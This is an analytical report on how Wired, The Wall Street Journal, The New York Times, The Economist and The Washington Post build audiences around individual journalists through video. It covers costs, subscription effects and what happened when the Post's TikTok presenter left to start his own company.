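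Drummond gives reporting most of the credit for the growth in subscriptions. In a Business Insider interview excerpted in *How DOGE and Trump helped Wired add 62K subs in two weeks* (Roush, 2025), she attributed the surge to political coverage, particularly of DOGE and Musk. In April 2026, she told Tobitt that the past year's growth had come "just off the back of our journalism". She mentioned stories about Jeffrey Epstein, Meta and competition for AI researchers, and said reporting on immigration raids had brought a further rise in subscriptions in 2026. Her most important decision seems to have been setting up a politics team of three reporters and two editors in 2023, shortly after she took the job.

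The effects of the reporting and the writers' visibility are hard to separate completely, though. While the DOGE stories were appearing, executive editor Brian Barrett explained them in a free weekly newsletter, and some people may have subscribed because they had come to trust him. When Wired invited subscribers to a video call with its journalists that February, more than 1,000 signed up, which shows that there was demand for contact with the writers before Wired built a subscription around it. But that number was equal to less than 2% of the people who had just subscribed, and the reporting had probably made those who signed up interested in the writers.

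The July offer is even harder to judge, because Wired changed the newsletters, the livestreams and the price at about the same time. Adweek reported a 31% rise in one month, but a single big story can have that effect. Wired was also preparing posters for its politics issue in New York, Los Angeles and other cities, with codes that people could scan to subscribe, and these may have contributed to later sign-ups.

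The best evidence for the offer may be that Wired's subscriber total did not fall in 2026. People who took the $1 deal in February 2025 finished their first year in February 2026, when many might have been expected to cancel. Yet Wired had more than 500,000 subscribers by June, slightly above the audited figure for the second half of 2025. The newsletters and livestreams may have persuaded some of the $1 subscribers to stay, but the immigration stories were also bringing in new subscribers, which could have hidden a large number of cancellations.

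Wired's promotion of its writers probably brought in a minority of the people who joined in 2025. It may have done more to keep them, but the public figures don't show how many stayed.

### What data would separate the causes

Wired could start by comparing its daily count of new subscriptions with the dates of major stories, new video series and the July offer to see which of them people responded to. It could also look at the last article each person read before paying, but that would leave out any videos they had seen earlier, so Wired would need to ask new subscribers whether they could name any of its writers.

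Comparing renewal rates between subscribers who read the writers' newsletters or join livestreams and those who don't would almost certainly overstate the plan's effect, since people who already like Wired are more likely both to do these things and to renew. Goldstein's observation that reading time rises for journalists who take part in the comments has a similar weakness, because popular journalists may also be the ones who enjoy talking to readers.

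An experiment would avoid this problem. Wired could send a random half of its new subscribers personal invitations to livestreams and forums, then compare the two halves' renewals a year later. To test the videos, it could pay to promote a reporter's series in randomly chosen American cities and compare new subscriptions there with those in other cities. The video test would have to run for several months because Drummond expects viewers to take time to become subscribers.

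## The Wall Street Journal: training reporters to build their own audiences

While Wired built its plan around its best-known writers, The Wall Street Journal, the American business newspaper, wants many more of its reporters to have a following. Over the winter of 2025–26, it set up a newsroom team called the Talent Lab to teach them how to build one. Much of the training covers reporters' personal accounts, which the Journal doesn't own.

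### What the Talent Lab does

In August 2025, the Journal was advertising for a "talent coach" to set social media goals with reporters, according to Sundberg (2026), in *WSJ's Talent Lab is staffing up*. The job went to Myles Tanzer, who had run video, social media and newsletters for the Journal's magazine and style desk. He started as the Talent Lab's deputy director in January 2026. The director, Devin Smith, had joined in December from USA Today, where she launched a creator network for its sports group. Digiday dates the lab's launch to the spring, which is probably when regular training began.

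By the summer, nearly 200 journalists had attended the Journal's group sessions. Smaller groups take turns getting one-on-one coaching, but the Journal has not said how many journalists those groups include.

When The Wall Street Journal advertised for a director, it listed workshops on filming vertical video alone, practice for interviews and public appearances, question-and-answer sessions with subscribers, and online safety. The lab also helps reporters with newsletters and podcasts. Some of the teaching is very basic. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The trustworthiness coach*, Smith says reporters often ask her what to wear and what to do with their hands. (On television, she tells them to rest their hands on the table.)

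Smith also works out a "development track" with individual reporters. One might start a video series, while another might tell followers about their requests for government records. Smith likes the second idea because it shows how a reporter's work differs from that of most creators. It costs almost nothing, but announcing a request too early also tells competitors what the reporter is working on.

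The Journal already had social media and video teams, but Smith says nobody was responsible for reporters' personal accounts. As at Deutsche Welle, journalists who resign keep those accounts' followers, so the Journal is paying to build audiences it could lose.

### How a story becomes a video

The social media team, which is separate from the lab, makes videos for the Journal's own accounts and helps reporters with theirs. The fullest description of its work comes from one of its own editors, Pegher (2026), in *How The Wall Street Journal is reaching the next generation on TikTok*. Another, Gianna Barberia, explains the daily routine in Storybench's *How Wall Street Journal Social Media Editor, Gianna Barberia, is Expanding Engagement*. Together they describe roughly these steps:

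1. Editors look through the day's stories and decide which would suit which platform. A story might become a video, a graphic, a thread on X or a post on the reporter's own account.
2. The team gives each video a purpose. It can start a conversation, as a video about tariffs on Italian pasta did. It can join one that people are already having, as when a sports reporter went to a curling rink during the Winter Olympics. Or it can show reporting and storytelling that people can't find elsewhere, such as a look inside the Titan submersible.
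3. A social video producer takes on one of three roles. As a coach, the producer shows the reporter how to set up the light and microphone and film alone. For a complicated story, the producer works as a translator, turning the article into something that makes sense as a short video. The producer can also present the video.
4. The producer or reporter writes a script, films and edits. Every video has subtitles.
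5. The video goes out on the reporter's account, the Journal's account or both.

Barberia's team has found that viewers get bored and swipe away if a video opens on the person telling the story, so the team opens with a strong image instead. This finding fits a little awkwardly with a plan based on the appeal of reporters' personalities. It suggests that people who don't know the reporter stop scrolling for the story, and the reporter has to win them over afterwards.

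Three videos that Pegher mentions show how the work can be divided:

| Video | Reporter's part | Social media team's part | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arrow on the fuel gauge | Ben Cohen wrote the column and posted the video | Helped to produce it | Cohen's LinkedIn account, then the Journal's TikTok and Instagram |
| A party for people named Ryan | Ryan Knutson, a podcast host, went to the party, filmed behind the scenes and presented | Produced it from the inside footage | The Journal's TikTok |
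| Bad Bunny fans learning Spanish | Elias Leight did the reporting | Produced and presented it | The Journal's TikTok |

Cohen's video began as a column, published around the start of 2026, about Jim Moylan, an engineer at Ford. Gruber (2026) quotes much of the story in *Jim Moylan and the Moylan Arrow*. On a rainy day some 40 years earlier, Moylan stopped a company car at a petrol pump and found he had parked on the wrong side. He got soaked, returned to the office and began typing a memo before taking off his coat. He proposed a small dashboard symbol to show which side the tank was on. Ford put it in upcoming models within months, and other carmakers copied it.

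The team's choice of this story makes sense because most drivers have made Moylan's mistake, many have never noticed the arrow, and anyone with a car can check. The story also has an obvious opening image, a fuel gauge, which avoids the problem of starting on Cohen's face. It fits two of the three purposes, since Cohen had details that other outlets lacked, including the original memo, and the subject gets people talking. Gruber, a technology blogger, responded to the column by recalling when he first spotted an arrow.

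LinkedIn was a sensible place to start. Barberia says its users closely resemble the Journal's readers. The Journal's staff also share a messaging channel with LinkedIn's news editors, who request posts from Journal reporters and notify users about them. Pegher says the video did exceptionally well on Cohen's account and that the team then posted it on the Journal's TikTok and Instagram pages. She doesn't say how many views it got or how many people went on to read the column.

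The Journal posted Cohen's video on his account first, which let him gain the followers, and then reused it. Knutson's video made the Journal's own account more personal, but anyone who followed that account was following the newspaper rather than him.

### A million followers

The Journal's TikTok account had passed one million followers by March 2026, after posting about 1,700 videos since 2022. Pegher presents the Talent Lab as part of the strategy behind this growth, but the lab could not have contributed much, because its director had been in the job for less than four months and the account had been running for more than three years. If anything, the credit belongs to the social video producers.

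They are also followers of the newspaper, while the lab is meant to build followings for individual reporters. The growth of reporters' own accounts and newsletters after their training would be a better measure of the lab, but the Journal hasn't published those figures.

The number is hard to judge even as a measure of the account's own success. Julia Munslow, who leads the Journal's social video strategy and presents some of the videos, had earlier launched a TikTok account for Yahoo News that reached a million followers in less than a year, according to *WSJ's Munslow moves to London as senior editor* (Roush, 2025). That was in 2020, when TikTok was growing very fast, and Yahoo covers general news. Follower counts depend heavily on an account's subject and when it started, so the comparison doesn't mean the Journal's result is poor.

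A newspaper that sells subscriptions also can't learn most of what it needs to know from a follower count. TikTok shows people many videos from accounts they don't follow, and people who followed an account in 2022 may no longer see its videos. Pegher says the Journal's videos are meant to remind subscribers what they are paying for and to give everyone else a reason to subscribe, but the count doesn't show how many followers already subscribe.

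Barberia says clicks and conversions (people taking a step the Journal wants, such as subscribing) are among the first things her team checks. She says Facebook, X, LinkedIn, Threads, Bluesky and WhatsApp send the most people to the Journal's site. TikTok, where the Journal has had its best-known social media success, is not on her list and so probably sends it few readers. Cohen's LinkedIn post may have been worth more to the Journal than a TikTok video with many times the views.

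The Journal's digital-only subscriptions averaged 4.66 million in the quarter to 30 September 2026, up from 4.46 million in the previous quarter, according to Editor and Publisher's *News Corp revenue rises, with growth across most segments*. But this increase can't show whether the videos work. Even if one in a hundred of the TikTok followers had subscribed during that quarter, which would be remarkable, they would account for only 10,000 of the 200,000 extra subscriptions. A big news story or a change in discounts could easily hide an effect of that size. The Journal has not published figures on whether people who follow its reporters keep their subscriptions for longer.

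The lab could produce better evidence fairly easily, because it coaches reporters one group at a time. If it chose the first group at random, it could compare those reporters with the ones still waiting, for example on how many subscribers return to each reporter's articles or sign up for their newsletters.

### What it costs in staff

Reporters can decline to appear in videos. Smith told Columbia Journalism Review that the lab doesn't push people into video, because viewers can tell when someone doesn't want to be there. Pegher accepts that some reporters would rather report and write, and says producers make sure their work still gets a video. This addresses one objection raised by reporters elsewhere, but someone else then has to make the video.

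Evans says the Journal hasn't had to hire many people for its video push and mostly needed project management. Two job adverts give a rough idea of the cost. The advert for the lab's director offered $195,000 to $225,000 a year. *Social Video Journalist*, an advert from the Journal's parent company, Dow Jones, offers $85,000 to $110,000 for a similar producer at MarketWatch, a sister title. That person would pitch, film, edit and present videos, and work with reporters on theirs.

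The Journal has posted 1,700 TikTok videos, or eight to ten a week, depending on when in 2022 it started. Assuming a producer can make two or three a week, the account needs three to five producers. Their salaries and the director's would total roughly $450,000 to $775,000 a year, excluding the deputy director, benefits and equipment.

Reporters' time could easily cost more. The Journal doesn't pay them extra for social media work, which a spokesperson described to Columbia Journalism Review as an extension of how the paper helps its journalism reach people. But if 100 of the nearly 200 journalists who attended training spent half a day a week on their accounts, that would take the equivalent of ten full-time reporters. At an assumed $150,000 each, that adds $1.5 million.

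Even so, the plan wouldn't have to work very well to pay for itself. If a subscriber brings in $200 a year, the higher cost estimate of about $2.3 million would equal the payments of some 11,400 subscribers, or one in every 400 of the Journal's digital-only total. A newspaper with fewer subscribers would need a much larger effect to cover the same team. The calculation also leaves out the value of the articles those reporters would otherwise have written, which may be the most important loss for a newspaper that sells exclusive business reporting.

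### What outsiders and insiders say

Columbia Journalism Review published the main outside account of the lab in December 2026. It is largely an interview with Smith and doesn't test the lab's results. Smith said "That's on us" when the interviewer raised the difficulty of turning trust in a reporter into a paid subscription to a newspaper.

Unnamed people inside the company have criticized the Journal's larger video projects more harshly. According to *Division within WSJ's video efforts* (Roush, 2026), the media newsletter Breaker described the video department as "floundering" after two departures in November and reported a "turf war" between the newsroom and Dow Jones executives who are planning a separate video operation. Another newsletter, Status, quoted a person who said that Dow Jones never understands what video costs and always overestimates what it will earn (Roush, 2026, *WSJ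 interviewing candidates for video show*).

These sources may have their own reasons to complain, and a studio show costs far more than a reporter with a phone. The Journal has also tried this before on a smaller scale. Its programme with YouTube, "Journalist as Creators", ended in 2024, according to Digiday.

According to Status, Dow Jones wants an established business journalist with video experience to present its new show, and one source described Andrew Ross Sorkin and Stephanie Ruhle, both well known from American television, as the ideal. Yet the programme for a June conference, Digital Content Next's *The WSJ Talent Lab* (2026), described the lab as an "internal talent model" that would place the Journal's own personalities in its projects and products. Dow Jones could reasonably hire an outside presenter and still develop its own reporters, since presenting a regular show takes experience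 that few newspaper reporters have. But reporters who get no extra pay for building a following may be less keen to do so if the most prominent jobs go to outsiders. Status also reported that the newsroom knew little about the plans for the show, which would make it hard for the lab to prepare anyone for it.

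## The New York Times: reporters on video inside the publisher's own app

The New York Times has built its plan around its own site and app, though it also posts videos of its reporters on third-party platforms. If a reporter resigns, people who watched that reporter in the app still have the app. The Wall Street Journal, by contrast, trains its reporters partly for personal accounts that it doesn't own.

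The Times puts short videos of its correspondents on its homepage and inside articles, often beside the written version of the same story. On 22 October 2025 it added a Watch tab to its main app, where people swipe through vertical videos as on TikTok. The clips generally last no more than three minutes, according to Axios' *NYT to debut new TikTok-like "Watch" tab in its app* (2025). Times staff make the clips and editors choose which ones to include, whereas TikTok's software selects videos for each user.

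### Which videos are reporter videos

Much of the Watch tab is cooking videos, product reviews, sport and excerpts from opinion podcasts, rather than reporters explaining the news. Meredith Kopit Levien, the company's chief executive, distinguished between the main kinds of video for investors in August, in The New York Times Company's *Q2 2026 New York Times Co Earnings Call* (2026), and added short series to the list in November.

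| Kind of video | What people see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter video | A reporter explains what they found and how they found it | A correspondent on the war in Iran |
| Short series | A named journalist returns regularly with short videos | Vanessa Friedman, the fashion critic |
| News clips | Brief footage of an event | Rescuers searching rubble after a storm |
| Visual investigations | Journalists piece together footage from many sources to establish what happened | The bombing of a school in Minab, Iran |
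| Shows | Long programmes, including filmed podcasts | The Athletic's daily World Cup show |

Only the first two are close to what the executives in the Reuters Institute survey had in mind. Reporter videos add to reporters' usual work, since someone who has written an 800-word article or contributed to a live blog also records an explanation of it. Kopit Levien called the format "inherently humanizing and trust-building" because viewers see who did the reporting. She did not mention reporters answering viewers' comments, which Johanna Rüdiger of Deutsche Welle treats as half the job.

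Most of the company's figures cover all kinds of video together. In October 2025 the Times was producing 75 hours of video a month. That would be 1,500 three-minute clips, but a single hour-long show adds as much to the total as 20 of them. By August 2026 it was making "thousands of new videos each quarter". Even 2,000 a quarter would be about 22 a day. Kopit Levien said many of the new videos were reporter videos.

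The Times has told investors that the number of reporter videos more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026, according to TheWrap's *Cutting Through the Noise* (2026). It has not given investors a separate count of these videos. In August, Kopit Levien said the Times was "nowhere near done" introducing the format across the newsroom.

Solana Pyne, the Times's video director, told Press Gazette that people tend to watch the clips to the end. She named three kinds that do well: footage from the scene of a disaster, breaking news, and videos in which a reporter offers analysis or exclusive reporting. The event probably attracts viewers to the first two kinds more than the reporter does. The reporter's knowledge matters in the third, but that isn't quite the same as having a following. The Journal's social media team found something similar when it stopped opening videos on the reporter's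 face.

### The case for keeping viewers in the app

The simplest argument for putting video in its own app is that the Times keeps all the income from advertisements it sells there, while YouTube and TikTok keep a large part of the income from advertisements on their platforms. The Times planned to start testing vertical video advertisements in the app's Watch tab in early 2026.

If the app showed one advertisement for every ten clips and advertisers paid $10 per 1,000 showings, the Times would earn $1 for every 1,000 clips people watched. At the five cents per 1,000 views assumed earlier for YouTube Shorts, a clip would need 20 times as many views to earn the same amount. These rates are only illustrative, but they suggest that a modest audience in the app could be worth more than a very large one on Shorts.

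The Times also learns more about people who watch in its app. EMARKETER's *New York Times' Watch tab could offer brands a new high-trust video* treats this data as one of the tab's attractions, along with the extra advertising space. Advertisers pay for the data because the Times can use it to describe the audiences for its different products in detail. The Times can also see whether logged-in subscribers who watch its reporters go on to renew, which it can't do on TikTok. It could hide the videos from a random group of subscribers and see whether more of them cancel.

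But most of the value probably comes from subscriptions. In the second quarter of 2026, digital subscribers paid an average of $9.94 every 28 days, or about $130 a year. At the advertising rates above, keeping one subscriber for another year is worth as much as 130,000 clip views. If reporter videos persuaded 1% of the Times's 13.22 million digital subscribers to stay a year longer than they otherwise would, that would bring in about $17 million.

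It is also less of a problem for a video to replace the article when people watch it in the Times's app. Kopit Levien has said that a short video can either give people all the information they need or lead them to read more (Barchart, 2026). Both outcomes are good for the company in its own app, because the viewer is using a product they pay for or might pay for. On TikTok, a viewer who learns all they wanted from the clip has little reason to visit the Times.

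### Why the Times still needs TikTok and YouTube

Jordan Vita, a vice-president of product, told Axios that the Times wanted formats that would engage "a younger, newer audience" who may not know it well. The Watch tab can't reach many of these people by itself, because they have to install the Times's app to see it. The Times is improving the app for people who use it without subscribing, but they have already heard of the Times.

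The Times therefore publishes on other platforms too. According to Quartr's summary of JPMorgan's 2025 technology and media conference, the Times uses TikTok and Instagram to attract new people and its own platforms to deepen their use of the Times. Kopit Levien sees a similar role for YouTube, particularly for longer shows. During the 2026 World Cup, The Athletic, the company's sports site, put a daily show on Amazon and short daily recaps on social media and in the app.

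Posting a clip on other platforms takes little extra work, but people who can see every reporter video on TikTok have less reason to open the Times app for them. Kopit Levien told investors that the company is "always calibrating" between letting people sample its work and giving them a substitute for it. It sometimes holds back its most valuable material, such as a video interview with Taylor Swift that it initially kept on its own site, according to TheWrap. A correspondent's two-minute explanation is much less exclusive, and other publishers will often have a similar one.

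The company wants to become "less reliant on the intermediaries", but it still depends on them. In its second-quarter results, it listed dependence on third-party platforms for attracting and keeping users as a risk, according to PPC Land (2026). The app itself reaches most phones through stores that Apple and Google run. Still, the Times is in a safer position than the publishers that made videos mainly for Facebook a decade ago, because no platform can decide to stop showing people what is in the Watch tab.

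### What the videos have cost and earned

The Times has not told investors how much it spends on video. Its chief financial officer, Will Bardeen, said in August that video journalism was one reason for higher pay and benefits. The accounting line that includes most journalism costs was $368 million in the second quarter, about $29 million more than a year earlier. Spending on video probably rose by much less than that, because the line also covers pay rises and new staff in the rest of the newsroom. Reporter videos would make up an even smaller part of the increase, because studio shows and visual investigations take far more production work per video.

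Advertising has grown quickly, but video has contributed little to that growth so far. Digital advertising revenue rose by 31.6% in the first quarter of 2026, which The New York Times Company (2026) attributed mainly to strong demand and more advertising space. It rose by 20.7% in the second quarter. When an analyst asked in August whether video was contributing, Kopit Levien said it was playing "a relatively minor role". Digital advertising was already growing by 20.3% in the quarter before the Watch tab opened, which is consistent with her answer.

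The subscription figures are harder to interpret. They come from the company's results, as reported by PPC Land, by Owen (2026) in *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*, and by Katz (2026) in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines*.

| Quarter | Net new digital subscribers | Growth in digital subscription revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|
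| July–September 2025 | 460,000 | 14.0% |
| October–December 2025 (Watch tab opens) | 450,000 | 13.9% |
| January–March 2026 | 310,000 | 16.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 280,000 | 16.4% |
| July–September 2026 | 420,000 | 14.6% |

The Times added 40,000 fewer subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025, despite making far more video. This doesn't show that the videos failed, because the 2025 figure included many people who bought cheap games subscriptions after the Times started charging for its Mini crossword that summer. Revenue grew faster in early 2026, but this may not have been because of the videos. Bardeen attributed the rise in revenue per subscriber to people moving off introductory offers and to a price increase, from $25 to $30, for some long-standing subscribers.

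Kopit Levien has told investors to expect this delay. She plans to increase production first, then viewing, then income. In November 2026, more than a year after the Watch tab opened, she still called video "a kind of long bet". That may be the right approach for a company with growing profits, but the results so far would look much the same whether the plan was working slowly or not working at all. The renewal rates of subscribers who watch reporter videos would be more informative, and the Times can measure them.

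### Whether the Times is an exception

The main evidence against the plan is that people increasingly watch news video elsewhere. Audience research has found that the share of people who watch it on publishers' own sites fell by five percentage points. In the United States, nearly three-quarters of people watch news videos online, and 61% of those do so on social media or YouTube, according to Briefly's *News publishers embrace vertical video with in-app "watch" tabs* (2025).

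In October 2025, however, the Times said that video consumption across its platforms had more than doubled in a year. In August 2026 Kopit Levien said that viewing was still growing both on the Times's platforms and elsewhere, though she gave no number.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because surveys usually measure how many people watch, while the Times reported how much they watch. For example, if 100 people each watch two videos on a site in one week, they make 200 views. If only 90 people watch in a week a year later, but they watch five videos each, views rise to 450 even though the site has fewer viewers.

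Publishing more videos can also raise total viewing. If the Times doubles the number of videos and total viewing doubles, the average video is watched no more than before. The Times can also raise the total by placing videos on a homepage that millions of people already open. The company hasn't said how many people use the Watch tab or how much they watched before the increase, so the doubling may have started from a low level.

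The Times is probably an exception to some extent. Many of its 13.76 million subscribers use the app regularly for news, games or recipes, and persuading them to watch something while they are there is much easier than persuading a stranger to leave TikTok. A regional newspaper whose readers mostly arrive from Google would therefore be unwise to expect the same result from a similar tab. The Reuters Institute, in an extract from its predictions for 2026 published by InPublishing, expected more publishers to add swipeable video to their sites and apps. This is least likely to bring new viewers to the publishers with the fewest regular visitors, which would gain the most from them.

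### The Economist puts names to its journalists

The Economist, a British weekly, is also trying to keep viewers in its own app. It added a video tab in 2025, as did CNN and The Washington Post. The Economist has traditionally published its articles without bylines, so that they express the view of the publication rather than of one writer. Many of its readers had therefore never known who wrote the articles, whereas Times readers could already see the names of the reporters who now appear on camera.

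The change began well before the current interest in creators. Economist journalists have presented podcasts under their own names for years, some sign newsletters, and many now appear in short videos. In autumn 2025 the magazine launched Insider, a subscriber video service on which its editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, and her colleagues discuss the news.

The Economist's Insider is closer to the Times's shows than to its reporter videos, since it consists of long studio discussions rather than quick explanations by the person who covered the story. Subscribers can watch people they have come to know argue about a subject, and The Economist keeps the full programmes for them rather than giving them away on YouTube. But anonymity used to make it hard for The Economist's writers to take readers with them when they left, and that protection weakens as subscribers get to know them better.

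## The Washington Post: what happened when its TikTok journalist left

Dave Jorgenson, who made The Washington Post's TikTok and YouTube videos, left in July 2025 after eight years at the paper and founded a video company called Local News International. The Post had spent six years making him well known on video. It kept its accounts, but by January 2026 his videos were getting far more views on YouTube than those on the Post channel he used to present. In the Reuters Institute survey, 39% of executives feared losing journalists this way.

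### How the Post made him well known

The Post hired Jorgenson in 2017, partly to reach younger people on YouTube. His first, satirical channel there gained about 6,000 followers in two years, he told Status. He then read an article about TikTok and persuaded Micah Gelman, the Post's head of video, to let him open an account in 2019. Marty Baron, then the executive editor, appeared in an early sketch, which made it easier to recruit other senior reporters.

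In 2022 Jorgenson began reposting the TikToks on the old satire channel, which the Post renamed Washington Post Universe. The channel passed a billion views in June 2025. By then the Post had hired Carmella Boykin and Chris Vazquez as co-hosts, and Lauren Saks, an editor, had approved more than 4,000 of the videos.

In February 2025 the Post started producing Local News International, a weekly series for Jorgenson's personal YouTube channel, according to Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post’s TikTok guy will publish a Post-produced news series* (2025). Post staff worked on the animation, sound and production.

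Ryan Kellett, a specialist in news audiences, told Nieman Lab that publishers should try such arrangements. Most don't because they fear that the audience will leave with the journalist. Kellett called this "the Ezra Klein problem", after the blogger who left the Post in 2014 to co-found Vox. Jorgenson left the Post five months after Kellett's comments, and his new company had the same name as the series.

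He explained why he left in an interview with Molloy (2025), *From The Washington Post’s TikTok to his own media empire*. He had come to believe that "The Post needs me more than I need The Post", and he preferred working on his own channel. At the paper, he could mostly use only the Post's own reporting as a source. The Post had also offered a buyout to everyone who worked in video while he, its best-known presenter, was thinking about leaving.

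Four colleagues joined Jorgenson: Gelman, Saks, Vazquez and Sarah Hashemi, who had designed the channel's graphics. In an NPR interview carried by the Alaskan station KDLL (2025), he described this as "built-in infrastructure that we're lifting out of the Post". The Post therefore lost most of a working team, so it is hard to say how much of what followed was due to Jorgenson no longer appearing on screen.

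### What the YouTube figures show

The best-known figures come from Matthew Karolian, a digital media executive who published data from the analytics company Rival IQ in October 2025. *How Dave Jorgenson took the Washington Post video audience with him* (Brooker, 2026) reports that views of the Washington Post Universe channel fell 85%, from 54 million in April 2025 to 8.2 million in September. The comparison covers only that channel, not the Post's larger main one.

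Measuring the fall from April, the channel's peak, makes it look as steep as possible. Daily figures in vidIQ's *Washington Post Universe YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) add up to about 30 million views in the 30 days to 22 July, the day the news of his departure came out. If the two companies count views in the same way, about half of the fall had already happened by then. The drop from 30 million to September's figure is still 73%.

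The earlier decline could have had several causes. April may have been a good month for news, or Jorgenson may have been putting more of his effort into his own channel. If he was, his departure was gradual and also caused part of the early losses.

Washington Post Universe probably also lost some views because it posted fewer videos. The channel had about 1,220 videos in July 2025. If it posted nearly all of them after switching to short videos in 2022, it averaged around 30 a month. In January 2026 it posted nine.

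Brooker compared the channels for that month, which gives a better idea of how each video did:

| Channel, January 2026 | Videos | Total views | Average views per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local News International, YouTube | 14 | 22.4 million | over 1.5 million |
| Washington Post Universe, YouTube | 9 | 3.2 million | 355,000 |
| Washington Post main channel, YouTube | 139 | 20.7 million | 148,000 |
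| Local News International, TikTok | 13 | 2.2 million | 169,000 |
| Washington Post Universe, TikTok | 8 | 1.9 million | 242,000 |

On YouTube, Jorgenson's average video had more than four times as many views as one on his old channel at the Post. On TikTok, the Post's average was over 40% higher than his. Its TikTok account had nearly two million followers when he left, compared with his 220,000 in early 2026, and those followers apparently still brought it views without him. These averages come from a handful of videos, and TikTok had a week of glitches around that time, so the TikTok result could easily be different in another month. But the claim that he took the audience with him fits YouTube much better than TikTok.

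Hundreds of thousands of people had also cancelled their Post subscriptions since October 2024, when the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris for president. Some viewers may have lost interest in the paper rather than followed Jorgenson. Comparing its channel with similar ones at other publishers over the same months would help to separate these explanations.

Even if Jorgenson's departure explains most of the fall, few reporters could cause one like it. He had been the channel's main presenter for years, and its humour was largely his. If a reporter who makes one in 20 of a publisher's videos left, the fall would probably be much smaller.

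The lost views also cost the Post very little in direct income. At the five cents per 1,000 views assumed earlier for YouTube Shorts, 46 million fewer views would cost it about $2,300 a month. (vidIQ estimated that the channel earned at least $75,000 a month, but that implies $2.50 or more per 1,000 views, which is far too high for Shorts.) The more important loss was contact with people who might subscribe later. Jorgenson told Status that the average viewer was in their early 20s, and that in two surveys, each with more than 10,000 responses, viewers overwhelmingly said the videos had made them trust the paper more. But fans who answer a channel's survey are likely to be generous, and the surveys don't show how many respondents ever paid for the Post.

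### Who keeps what

In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees make as part of their job, so the Post kept the archive and could leave every sketch online. But copyright doesn't protect a general idea, such as explaining the news through sketches in which the presenter plays someone confused. Jorgenson was therefore free to carry on in the same style, and he did so immediately.

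A revenue-share deal works differently. The journalist and the publisher agree to split what a show earns, and the contract can also settle who owns the show. This is roughly how the two arrangements compare, though individual contracts vary:

| | Ordinary employment | Revenue-share deal |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's official accounts | Publisher keeps them | Publisher keeps them |
| Journalist's personal accounts | Usually the journalist's, but open to dispute if used for work | Journalist's |
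| Past videos or episodes | Publisher's | Whichever side the contract names |
| Name of the show | Usually the publisher's | Whichever side the contract names |
| Style and format | Either side can use them | Either side can use them |
| Email addresses of readers | Usually the publisher's | Negotiable |
| Advertising income | Publisher's | Split |

Jorgenson could not move the Post's followers to his own channels, as The Drop's *Washington Post’s TikTok Guy launches his own digital first news channels* pointed out. He started with about 102,000 subscribers on YouTube, while the Post's channel, Washington Post Universe, had 682,000. But no contract could stop those subscribers from ignoring the Post's videos and looking for his, even if they stayed subscribed.

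Personal accounts cause the most trouble when nobody has written down who owns them. PhoneDog, an American phone review website, sued a former writer, Noah Kravitz, who left in 2010 and kept a Twitter account with about 17,000 followers. It asked for $2.50 per follower per month for eight months, or $340,000. The two sides settled in 2012 and Kravitz kept the account, so the court never decided who owned the followers.

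The Post had apparently settled at least part of this question, or chosen not to fight over it, since Jorgenson kept both his personal channel and the name of a series that Post staff had helped to make. Kellett advised other publishers to agree in advance what each side gets. The publisher might get a link to its site, an invitation to subscribe or a newsletter sign-up.

Vox Media, an American publisher, shares the revenue from the podcast *Pivot* with its presenters, the technology journalist Kara Swisher and the marketing professor Scott Galloway. They renewed the deal in 2025. Vox Media sells the advertising and helps to produce and distribute the show. If, for example, a show like this earned $5 million a year and the presenters took 60%, they would get $3 million and the publisher would pay its costs out of the other $2 million. The publisher would give up most of the income, but the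 presenters would have a good reason to stay, and both sides would know when the contract ends.

Such a deal can also let the journalist work for more than one company. Swisher presented a podcast for The New York Times from 2020 to 2022 while continuing with *Pivot*.

This would have been much harder with Jorgenson's short videos. At five cents per 1,000 views, even the 54 million views in April 2025 would have earned about $2,700, and half of that would be too little to persuade anyone to stay. The Post would have needed a larger source of revenue to share, such as sponsorship, paid memberships or a commission on new subscriptions.

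### What a publisher could do about it

The simplest precaution is to have several presenters, so that viewers get used to more than one person. The Post did this, but its YouTube views still fell after Jorgenson left, even though Boykin stayed and ran the accounts with Joseph Ferguson. Vazquez, the other co-host, went with Jorgenson, as colleagues who work closely together may do. A publisher that rotates presenters often enough to avoid depending on any of them may also lose the familiarity that makes people watch creators.

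Higher pay is another option, but newsrooms tend to attach it to management jobs. In *Defusing Misinformation Through Humor*, a 2026 interview in Columbia Journalism Review, Jorgenson said the Post liked to reward success by promoting people to editor or manager. He wanted to earn more while still making videos. A publisher could create a senior role for presenters, but that wouldn't have given him a say in the paper's direction or the freedom to use other outlets' reporting.

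A publisher could go further by funding a journalist's new company in return for a minority stake, so that it gains if the company grows. The Post could have had a share in Local News International. But a minority owner can't stop the founders from criticising the publisher or competing with it, and journalists with a large following may not need the money. Giving journalists shares in their employer doesn't always keep them either. Puck, an American news company, gives its writers shares, but Tara Palmeri left in 2025 to work for herself.

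Publishers can also restrict outside work, for example by banning personal channels about the news or by stopping people from joining a competitor for a period after they leave. Washington, D.C., where the Post is based, bans such noncompete clauses for most employees below a fairly high salary. A ban on personal channels would have deprived Jorgenson of a head start of some 100,000 subscribers, but he gained three times that number in the following year, so it would probably only have delayed him. It might also have made him leave sooner.

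None of these measures would reliably have kept him. But the Post got six years of videos before he left, which a publisher might reasonably consider a good return on a small team's salaries.

### What the Post did next

The Post announced new jobs focused on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram around the time Jorgenson left. It also had a unit called WP Ventures, or the "third newsroom", for stories meant to appeal to people on social media. Its head, Krissah Thompson, left in the same month as Jorgenson, according to TheWrap's *Washington Post’s ‘TikTok Guy’ and Head of WP Ventures Both Exit Paper*. In a memo obtained by Fox News, she and the unit's general manager said WP Ventures would become a space "alongside — but outside — the newsroom". Working outside the newsroom may have made experiments easier, but it also separated the people who understood social media from the reporters who might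 have appeared in the videos.

Ripple, another project, would bring in outside writers instead of promoting the Post's own. Mediaite's *Washington Post Planning to Bring in ‘Nonprofessional Writers’* describes the plan, which The New York Times first reported. The Post would publish opinion articles from other newspapers, popular Substack writers and eventually amateurs, who would get help from an AI writing coach. The articles would be free to read on the Post's site and app, separate from its opinion section.

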